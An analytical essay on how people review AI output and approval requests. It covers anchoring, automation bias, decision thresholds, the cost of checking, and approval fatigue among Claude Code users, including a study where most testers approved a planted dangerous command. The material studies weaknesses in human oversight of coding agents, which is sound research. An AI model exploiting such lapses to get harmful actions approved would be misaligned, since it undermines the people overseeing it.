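Suppose a doctor sees an AI's estimate that 40% of the cells in a sample are cancerous. She examines the sample carefully and settles on 35%, when she would have said 28% without the AI. This is anchoring without automation bias, because the AI's number raised her estimate but didn't replace her own examination. If a programmer approves a command without reading it because the agent is usually right, he shows automation bias but not anchoring, since he made no estimate that the proposal could shift.

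Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tried to measure both in pathology, the study of tissue samples. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with the same images and an AI's estimate for each. In both rounds, they had ten seconds per image for half the set and no time limit for the rest. The AI was a working system, highly accurate on about half the images but with substantial errors on the others.

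The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. The experts made 560 estimates with the AI. In 38 of these, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also fell. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to the correct side, again in agreement with the AI.

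The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert's first estimate was wrong. Wrong advice could not have overturned a right judgement in those cases, so the rate among the remaining estimates must be higher. On the other hand, some experts might have changed their answers anyway. Estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and no group repeated the task without the AI.

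Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common. There were 19 among the 280 estimates made with a time limit and 19 among the 280 made without one. The average error in these cases was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. But with so few cases and a wide spread of errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

To measure anchoring, researchers often calculate the weight of advice. If *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, then:

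weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If the true figure is 22%, moving halfway towards the AI's estimate takes her across the 25% line, and her yes-or-no decision about the DNA test would be wrong.

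Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model to predict each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55. Under time pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. A separate measure of reliance on the AI also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. Time pressure seems to have increased the AI's influence on final estimates, even though it didn't lead to more reversals.

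Moving towards advice can make a judgment more accurate. The average of two equally good estimates is usually more accurate than either one, and the experts' average error fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. They also gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. That difference probably overstates how well they told good advice from bad. An expert who first judged an image badly is likely to get closer to the truth on a second look, and so closer to an accurate AI's estimate, even without seeing that estimate.

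The experiment can't separate anchoring from automation bias, because the researchers used the same movement towards the AI's numbers as a sign of both. They treat anchoring as one aspect of automation bias. To separate them, researchers could tell some experts that the same numbers came from a colleague or were random, and record how thoroughly each expert examined the image. If experts moved equally far towards the numbers whatever the source, that would point to anchoring. An expert who examined less of the image only when the numbers came from the AI would show automation bias.

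Experts' confidence was a poor sign of how independently they judged. Those who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more.

### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

A machine can also change how much evidence people want before they say yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates this from sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer distinguishes right proposals from harmful ones. How good a proposal has to look before the reviewer approves it is called the decision threshold, or criterion.

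Both can be calculated from two rates. Let *H* be the share of right proposals that the reviewer allows and *F* the share of harmful ones that they allow, which is the false approval rate. The function *z* turns each share into a distance along a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means that the reviewer tells the two kinds of proposal apart better. A lower *c* means that they approve more readily. Here are two invented reviewers with the same sensitivity:

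| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals allowed | 69% | 93% |
| Harmful proposals allowed | 7% | 31% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 2 | 2 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct answers if half the proposals are harmful | 81% | 81% |

In a test with equal numbers of right and harmful proposals, the two reviewers would get the same score, even though the lenient one lets through more than four times as many harmful actions.

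Real figures can be much worse than either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted an AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Treating adoption as approval gives a sensitivity of about 0.5 and a criterion of about −0.5, meaning they accepted readily and could barely tell good suggestions from bad. The AI had low confidence on these questions, so they were probably hard for people too. Some people may also have reached the suggested answer on their own.

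Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether an AI's recommendations move the threshold. They gave 290 people in Britain word puzzles. In each puzzle, participants saw 16 words and decided whether a particular theme was present. Everyone did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. One group worked without AI, and the other four had different kinds of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A lower criterion here means people needed less evidence to say the theme was present.

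| Help from the AI | Criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | 0.19 lower |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | 0.34 lower |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | 0.21 lower |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, with no recommendation | 0.09 lower (not statistically significant) |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity. People with only a recommendation were the fastest, at 28.9 seconds per puzzle, and those with tools but no recommendation were the slowest, at 48.5 seconds. In the groups that had a recommendation alone or with an explanation, the threshold fell from the first ten puzzles to the last ten. People who knew more about this kind of puzzle had higher sensitivity, but their threshold was not measurably different.

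A lower threshold isn't always worse, although Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". The baseline criterion was 1.16, so people without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. People with recommendations were less reluctant but still cautious. The best threshold depends on how common each answer is and how harmful each mistake would be, and no mistake on a puzzle does harm comparable to deleting a database. Each person solved only 20 puzzles, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference in sensitivity.

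The puzzles also differ from approval requests in what the AI can recommend. In the experiment it could recommend either answer, so readiness to say that the theme was present is not the same as readiness to agree with the AI. An agent that asks for approval always favours yes. If its requests shift the reviewer's threshold towards yes, the false approval rate will rise even if the reviewer is as good as ever at telling harmful commands from safe ones. This is plausible, but Benk and Miller didn't test it.

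A person's threshold might even shift before they see the machine's output. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a radiologist who knows that CAD marks are coming may be quicker to decide provisionally that a doubtful image is healthy, expecting the software to mark anything serious. If the software then marks nothing, the radiologist has no reason to reconsider. They could miss a cancer they would have caught without the software, even if they never changed an answer because of it. This is a conjecture, and it would be hard to confirm from records of radiologists' decisions. If it is right, asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer would not fully restore the judgement they would have made without the machine.

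## When accepting the machine's proposal is reasonable

A reviewer who readily approves a machine's proposals because it is usually right may be making a mistake or a sensible choice. Appropriate reliance means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting correct output is under-reliance.

These definitions classify each answer by how it turned out, which the reviewer can't know when the request appears. A programmer might sensibly decide not to check a routine command that turns out to be the rare one that does damage. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how people weigh beforehand how likely the machine is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and how much is at stake. People also have limited time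 and attention, so they may accept an answer unverified when checking it would take more than they have.

### From a record of approvals to a charge of bias

When people see a long run of approvals, such as coding-agent users produce, they may conclude that the reviewers are biased. That argument has several steps:

1. The reviewer approves nearly everything, including some harmful proposals.
2. The reviewer had better evidence than the machine, or could have got it.
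3. Looking at that evidence was worth the time it would have taken.
4. The reviewer could have foreseen that the proposal might be harmful.
5. Therefore the reviewer let the machine's output replace their own judgement.

The approvals support only the first step. Reaching the conclusion also requires showing that the reviewer had better evidence, a good reason to use it and some warning of the harm.

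### Whether the reviewer knew better

An agent that has just read forty files may identify which of them the project still uses more accurately than the programmer would, although the programmer often has information the agent lacks, such as which folders belong to a colleague.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate on each:

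| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, people would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. They must have rejected more right answers than wrong ones, because rejecting right answers is the only way to lose accuracy compared with accepting everything. In the bird task, people knew more than the AI and their judgement improved on its answers, so accepting everything would have wasted their knowledge.

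### When a check pays for itself

Even a reviewer with better evidence has to spend time looking at it. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is harmful, *d* the chance that checking catches the harm, *L* the loss if the action goes ahead, and *c* the cost of checking. A check prevents an average loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays if:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, and a 30-second check catches 80% of the harmful ones. Checking saves time overall only if approving a harmful proposal would waste more than 30 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8) = 37,500 seconds, or about 10 hours of work. If the worst likely outcome is two hours of lost work, a 30-second check saves less than six seconds of work on average. A programmer who never checks is using their time well in this case, even though they approve every harmful proposal and so have a false approval rate of 100%.

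The answer changes quickly with the chance of harm:

| Share of proposals that are harmful | Loss at which a 30-second check pays |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 104 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.4 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 20 | 12.5 minutes |

One agent's requests can fall in different rows. A programmer can reasonably approve every test run at a glance but still look inside every folder before letting the agent delete it. An average rate of harm across all the agent's requests would be a poor guide to either decision.

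The condition leaves out needless denials. If the programmer refuses a good command in 1% of checks, and each refusal wastes five minutes, that adds an average of about three seconds to each check and raises the 10.4 hours to about 11.5. The condition also leaves out what people learn from checking. Someone new to an agent doesn't know *p*, and someone who has stopped checking may not notice when an update changes it.

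If the request shows too little to reveal the harm, *d* is close to zero and reading it more carefully is a waste of time, however large the loss. A programmer who reads `npm test` for 30 seconds still hasn't seen the script it will run. They would have to open the script, which takes longer but might reveal the harm.

### Checking a reliable machine only occasionally

Moray and Inagaki use similar reasoning when they object that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. The best rate of checking a reliable machine may be low. A programmer who checks one request in 20, chosen at random, will leave 95% of harmful ones unchecked even if that is the right amount of checking. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, which discusses how accident investigators use the word, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that calling an operator complacent blames them for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems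 design".

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* quantifies the idea by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then measuring how much worse people's actual monitoring was. People whose automation was consistently highly reliable monitored less efficiently, which fits the usual charge of complacency. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

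In that model, the best rate of checking was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. This seems at odds with the condition above, possibly because the best rate also depends on how quickly a failure does damage and on what else needs watching. Either way, a low rate of checking can be rational even if the person has no good reason for it. We can't tell from the record alone whether a programmer worked out that checking wasn't worthwhile or just couldn't be bothered.

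### Irreversible harm and harm to other people

The 10-hour figure assumes that the loss can be repaired with more work. If the agent deletes files that have a backup, *L* is the time needed to restore them. If it deletes the only copy of a colleague's results, which took 500 hours to produce, a check is worth up to 24 minutes at the same values of *p* and *d*. No amount of work can make up for some losses, such as an injury or the exposure of someone's medical records, so the calculation can't justify skipping the check in those cases.

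Averages are also a poor guide to losses that a person or company can't recover from. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, a programmer who approves 1,000 requests unchecked has a 63% chance of allowing at least one harmful action. Using the 80% check on every request lowers that to 18%. The programmer can absorb the loss if each harmful action costs two hours, but the time saved by not checking wouldn't make up for destroying the company's only customer database.

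When a command could harm others, the reviewer spends time on the check but someone else suffers the loss. Suppose a harmful command would expose customers' records, and the customers would lose 1,000 hours in total and the programmer five. If the programmer counts only their own loss, a check is worth about 14 seconds, so a 30-second check isn't worthwhile. If they count the customers' losses too, a check is worth about 48 minutes.

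A programmer who skips this check may fully understand the risk. Skipping it is then unreasonable towards the customers, who never agreed to take that risk, but it isn't automation bias, and training people to distrust the machine wouldn't fix it.

### When saying no takes more work

Denying a request often takes more effort than approving it. A programmer can approve a command with one keystroke, but to get a different command they usually have to explain what they want. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this kind of extra work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States.

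Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some wrong. Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others did not have to. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

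Participants who had to supply the right value rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer right ones, so their accuracy didn't fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more willing to accept figures without making them worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

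A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no measurable difference. Participants may already have been trying their best, or the 75 pence bonus may have been too small.

The experiment also gives some realistic values for the checking condition. Participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for counting emissions, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. They spent about 48 seconds on each of the later tables. If checking a command took that long and one command in 1,000 were harmful, checking would save time on average if a harmful command destroyed more than 16 hours of work, assuming errors were as easy to spot as wrong digits. For errors as hard to spot as the rule-based ones, the threshold would be 43 hours.

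These numbers only illustrate the calculation. The 48 seconds include the time spent first reading the table. No group worked without the supposed AI figures, so the detection rates don't show how much those figures influenced people.

Other evidence suggests that careful checking can use up the time a machine saves. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), people labelled medical terms in clinical text. When the suggested label was right, they typically chose a label in five seconds instead of seven. When it was wrong, they took about five seconds longer than people working from scratch. At those speeds, suggestions save time overall only if fewer than about 29% are wrong. The participant with the second-lowest rate of accepting wrong labels took almost twice as long as the median.

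### Which errors a reviewer could foresee

When an approved command has done damage, it is fairer to ask whether the reviewer could have foreseen the danger of that type of action than whether they could have foreseen the particular mistake. Hindsight can make a mistake seem easier to spot than it was. Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones, so the wrong figures don't seem to have made them pause. A reviewer may have no warning that a particular deletion will destroy a colleague's work, but can still know that deletions sometimes do.

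The first three figures were all wrong for half of Beck's participants and all right for the other half. This made no difference to how participants judged the later figures, perhaps because some hadn't noticed the early errors. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have arrived with firm opinions about AI or judged each table on its own.

Among participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who viewed it more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. But that doesn't mean sceptics make better reviewers of agents. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favoured participants who tended to reject figures, and the sceptics also rejected more of the right ones. If only one command in 1,000 were harmful, most of the commands blocked by a reviewer with the same habit would be harmless.

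### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when the algorithm is more reliable. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms humans overall.

People may also reject advice because of how accepting it would make them look. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, while the answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time. The treatment group, which tested image concerns, followed the advice 4.5 percentage points less often. Its performance fell by 2.7 points, as expected from replacing 85% accuracy with 25% accuracy in 4.5% of cases.

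Relying too little on a machine can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement.

Experts can also give an AI's advice too little weight without rejecting it outright. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays. They saw some cases with an AI's prediction, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The researchers compared the estimates with the combined opinion of five chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

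The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's but didn't improve their average accuracy. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and made the estimates worse when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. So the radiologists had useful evidence of their own but combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

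Agarwal and colleagues modelled how people combine the two:

final log-odds = *w*₁ × evidence from the AI + *w*₂ × log-odds from the person's own evidence

Writing probabilities as log-odds lets a reasoner add separate pieces of evidence. An ideal reasoner gives the AI's prediction and their own judgment a weight of 1 each, after discounting any evidence the two share. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation bias if the weight on the AI's prediction (*w*₁) is larger than the weight on the person's own judgment (*w*₂), and automation neglect if it is smaller. The radiologists they studied showed automation neglect and also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

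These two mistakes can have opposite effects. Suppose a radiologist's own reading gives odds of 3 to 1 that a patient has pneumonia, and the AI's prediction, taken alone, would multiply those odds by four. If the AI has mostly picked up the same shadow as the radiologist, its prediction adds little, and the right multiplier may be only 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap but gives the AI half its proper weight would double the odds and reach 86%, moving too far towards the AI despite underweighting it.

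Agarwal and colleagues then weighed the harm from wrong diagnoses against the cost of radiologists' time, much as the checking condition compares *L* with *c*. They concluded that for most patients either the AI or a radiologist should decide alone, and that few cases should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction, which is the arrangement closest to an approval request. Better training could change this conclusion, because many more cases would suit that arrangement if radiologists used the predictions correctly.

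Across 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

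Their update on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers 420 papers and shows the same pattern. People working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, selection and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

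Like the averages from the screening trials, these don't show whether a reviewer would stop an agent's rare harmful action.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft in an image was friendly or hostile, then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong on the easier images, cadets switched their answers to follow it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the other group.

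Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. But the cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public got 52% right, barely better than guessing between two options. People that close to guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference, but five practice images are a rough measure of skill. They also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar.

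The study also reports "algorithm aversion" in about 45% of trials in both groups, but this figure is a poor measure of how often people rejected good advice. It counts anyone who didn't switch after correct advice, apparently including people whose first answer already agreed with it.

### Telling bias from sensible trust

A better test than counting approvals is to change the conditions and see whether the reviewer's behaviour changes with them:

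| Change | Sensible trust | Sign of bias |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer learns that the machine is less reliable than they thought | Checks more | Checks as little as before |
| A mistake would do more harm | Checks more | Checks as little as before |
| Decisive evidence becomes quick and easy to see | Uses it | Still follows the proposal |
| The same advice comes from an equally reliable person | Accepts it about as often | Accepts it less often than from the machine |

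Kahn and colleagues' cadets passed a version of the reliability test, switching their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Participants from the public made almost no distinction. The descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so heeding them couldn't improve anyone's score, but it was still a sensible response to what participants knew.

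The effort of checking is a weaker excuse for accepting a machine's proposal when the evidence is easy to see. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right and could read them at a glance, yet they followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. They were busy with other tasks, so even a glance took some attention, but checking still seems worthwhile.

Researchers could ask programmers to review a harmful deletion proposed by a coding agent, with the folder's contents either already on the screen or visible only after opening the folder. If programmers caught the harm only when the contents were already on the screen, the effort of checking would be a plausible explanation for the misses. If they missed it in both cases, but programmers who considered the same deletion without an agent's proposal caught it, that would be much stronger evidence of automation bias.

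## What repeated approval requests do to attention

A programmer who reads a coding agent's first ten requests carefully may be approving the fiftieth without reading it. Approval fatigue is this loss of care as the number of requests grows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, blames it on all the clicking that manual approval involves. But the term describes what happens without explaining it, and at least four different processes could be responsible:

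- Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that keeps coming back without consequence. The programmer sees the same box with the same question and takes in less of it each time.
- Vigilance declines when people keep watch for a long time. They notice less as the minutes pass, even if very little has happened.
- People often miss things that rarely appear. They are still looking, but they stop sooner or want stronger evidence before they say they have found something.
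- People learn rules from experience. If "allow" has been the right answer hundreds of times, the programmer may give it without looking at the command.

These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Misses should become more common when | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The person has seen many similar requests | Changing how requests look; time away from them |
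| Declining vigilance | The person has been watching for a long time, however few requests arrived | A break or a change of task |
| Rare targets | Harmful requests make up a smaller share of the total | More harmful requests, such as planted tests |
| Learned rule | Allowing this kind of request has always worked | A costly mistake that the person notices |

In a long session with a coding agent, all of these conditions occur together. The programmer sees more requests, spends more time watching and gathers more evidence that approving them is safe. If the programmer checks requests less carefully as the session goes on, any of these conditions could be the reason. Researchers could separate habituation from declining vigilance by showing one group 50 requests in ten minutes and another group the same 50 in two hours.

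### Security warnings that people stop seeing

The best evidence for habituation comes from computer security warnings. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes the abstract of a brain-imaging study. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with each later viewing.

Brain activity may fall simply because a familiar picture takes less effort to recognise, so lower activity doesn't prove that anyone made a worse decision. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, therefore added a three-week field experiment to a week of brain imaging and eye tracking. People downloaded a series of Android apps that displayed permission warnings (Temple University, 2017). Over the three weeks, they heeded the warnings much less often.

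Participants whose warnings changed appearance each time also became less careful, but much more slowly, and they were still heeding most warnings at the end. This slower decline points to habituation in particular, since changing a warning's appearance doesn't make risky apps more common or shorten the task.

Time away from the warnings helped less. Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018) quotes the researchers' finding that attention partly recovered from one day to the next, but not enough to offset the decline over the working week. Four variations in appearance were enough to sustain attention. It's unclear whether four would be enough for a coding agent, which can ask for permission hundreds of times a day. Even if a new appearance gets the programmer to look at the request, they still have to work out what the command would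 do.

### Long watches and rare targets

Norman Mackworth's experiments from the 1940s are the classic evidence for declining vigilance. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. During a two-hour watch, they missed more double jumps after the first half hour.

Participants watching Mackworth's pointer had to notice for themselves when to respond, whereas an approval request prompts the user to respond. Declining vigilance is therefore a bigger problem for someone monitoring an agent as it works than for someone answering its requests, although a tired programmer may still read a request less carefully.

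The best-known experiment on rare targets is *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner. Participants looked for tools among other objects in images that resembled baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Wolfe's later work suggests that the rarity of targets mainly shifts people's decision threshold and has less effect on their ability to tell targets from other objects. Mammogram readers seem to show the same shift, since the Swedish radiologists recalled far more healthy women when half the set had cancer than is usual in screening.

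Some of the misses may have happened because people pressed the wrong key. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect of rarity largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, because they often realised their mistake immediately. A later experiment by Wolfe's group found that people still missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct themselves. Giving programmers a few seconds to cancel a coding agent's command after approving it might catch accidental approvals, but it wouldn't help a programmer who still thinks the command is fine.

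### Learning that "allow" is the answer

People can also bring a habit of agreeing from elsewhere. Böhme and Köpsell (*Trained to accept?*, 2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent dialog, varying features such as the politeness of the request and the button text. Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made users less likely to consent. Users accepted the dialog more readily the more it resembled a software licence agreement.

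Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to accept such dialogs blindly. They used response times and visits to the help page to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones. The wording could also have had a more direct effect, since people may learn something useful from a button that makes refusal look like a real option. Either way, the experiment suggests that a programmer's response to an agent's first request may depend partly on thousands of earlier dialogs from other software.

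Prescription alerts are closer to approval requests because professionals answer them many times a day. Hospital software warns a doctor about problems such as a dangerous combination of drugs, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the warning. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

As with approvals, many of those overrides were probably right. The doctor may have chosen the combination deliberately, or the patient may have taken both drugs safely for years.

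In a 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, primary care clinicians were less likely to accept alerts when they received more of them, especially repeats for the same patient. But their response to a newly introduced alert didn't decline over time, although it should have if exposure alone wore people down. The clinicians may instead have learned which alerts contained nothing new, but the study was observational, so other differences between the cases could also explain the results.

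### What Claude Code users approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users click through by reflex.

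The 97% covers only requests that still reach a person, and many users have arranged to receive fewer. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a request, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which has much the same effect. It is unclear from the post whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Also, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

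In March, Anthropic had put the approval rate at 93%. If the two figures are comparable, the share of requests that users denied fell from 7% to 3%. Neither post gives the number of requests or the period covered, so the change may partly reflect different ways of counting.

The spread of allow rules should have lowered the approval rate. Suppose users deny 30 of 1,000 requests, and new rules then remove 500 safe requests. The same 30 denials now make up 6% of requests instead of 3%. Since the reported approval rate rose, something else must have outweighed this effect. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer commands worth denying.

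### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic also ran an experiment that measured false approvals directly, which an approval rate does not do. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

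Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command and 910 (86.4%) approved it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With this many testers, chance could shift the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way, but what the figure measures is much less certain.

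Fatigue during the session can explain only a small part of these approvals. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. If they had kept blocking at the early rate, about 179 would have caught the command instead of 143, so the decline accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 approvals. The rest must have had another cause, such as habits from earlier work, the low stakes of the test or a failure to recognise the command as dangerous.

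Even the decline from 17% to 5% may not be due to fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised session length or when the command appeared. If it didn't, people who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before the dangerous one.

Anthropic's figures, a 17% block rate early in the session and 5% after 50 prompts, could arise without anyone's attention declining if the mix of testers changed. Suppose that, throughout the session, careful testers block 25% of dangerous commands and hasty testers block 5%. If 60% of the people tested early are careful, the early rate is 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5% = 17%. If everyone tested after 50 prompts is hasty, the late rate is 5%.

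Randomising when the dangerous command appeared would largely rule this out, but a decline could still have any of the four causes. It could even be a reasonable response to experience. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, someone who starts with no idea how common dangerous requests are, and then sees *n* safe ones in a row, should estimate the chance that the next one is dangerous as:

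1 / (*n* + 2)

This puts the chance that the next request is unsafe at 14% after five safe requests and 2% after 50. The loss needed to justify a check is therefore more than seven times as large after 50 as after five. Real testers had some idea of the risk beforehand, but 50 safe requests still gave them reason to expect the next one to be safe.

### What the tester study leaves open

The testers had little to lose by approving. In a test environment, the loss *L* from the earlier checking condition is close to zero, so even a quick check may not be worthwhile. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

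But people don't necessarily become more careful when the stakes are higher. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. For six of seven kinds of action, the 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than the other developers did. The testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. It's therefore hard to say whether people at work would do better or worse than 13.6%.

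Anthropic reported that the testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands but didn't report how many safe ones they blocked, so we can't calculate their sensitivity (*d′*). If they blocked 3% of safe commands, the rate at which Claude Code users reject requests in general, their sensitivity was about 0.8, which is poor but better than guessing. If they also blocked 13.6% of safe commands, it was zero.

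Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the results also can't show how the errors are distributed among testers. About one tester in seven might catch nearly every dangerous command while the rest catch almost none, or every tester might catch about one command in seven. An employer could improve safety by choosing different reviewers in the first case, but would have to change the task in the second.

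Anthropic also didn't report a comparison group that judged the same commands without an agent proposing them. Some testers may have read the command and failed to see the danger because they lacked knowledge, which more attention wouldn't fix. Anthropic calls the commands "clearly dangerous" but doesn't list them in the post, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study to support making its own automated reviewer the default, and the same post says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The vendor recorded the testers' answers, which leaves less room for biased counting, but a company can also influence a result through the commands, tasks and testers it chooses.

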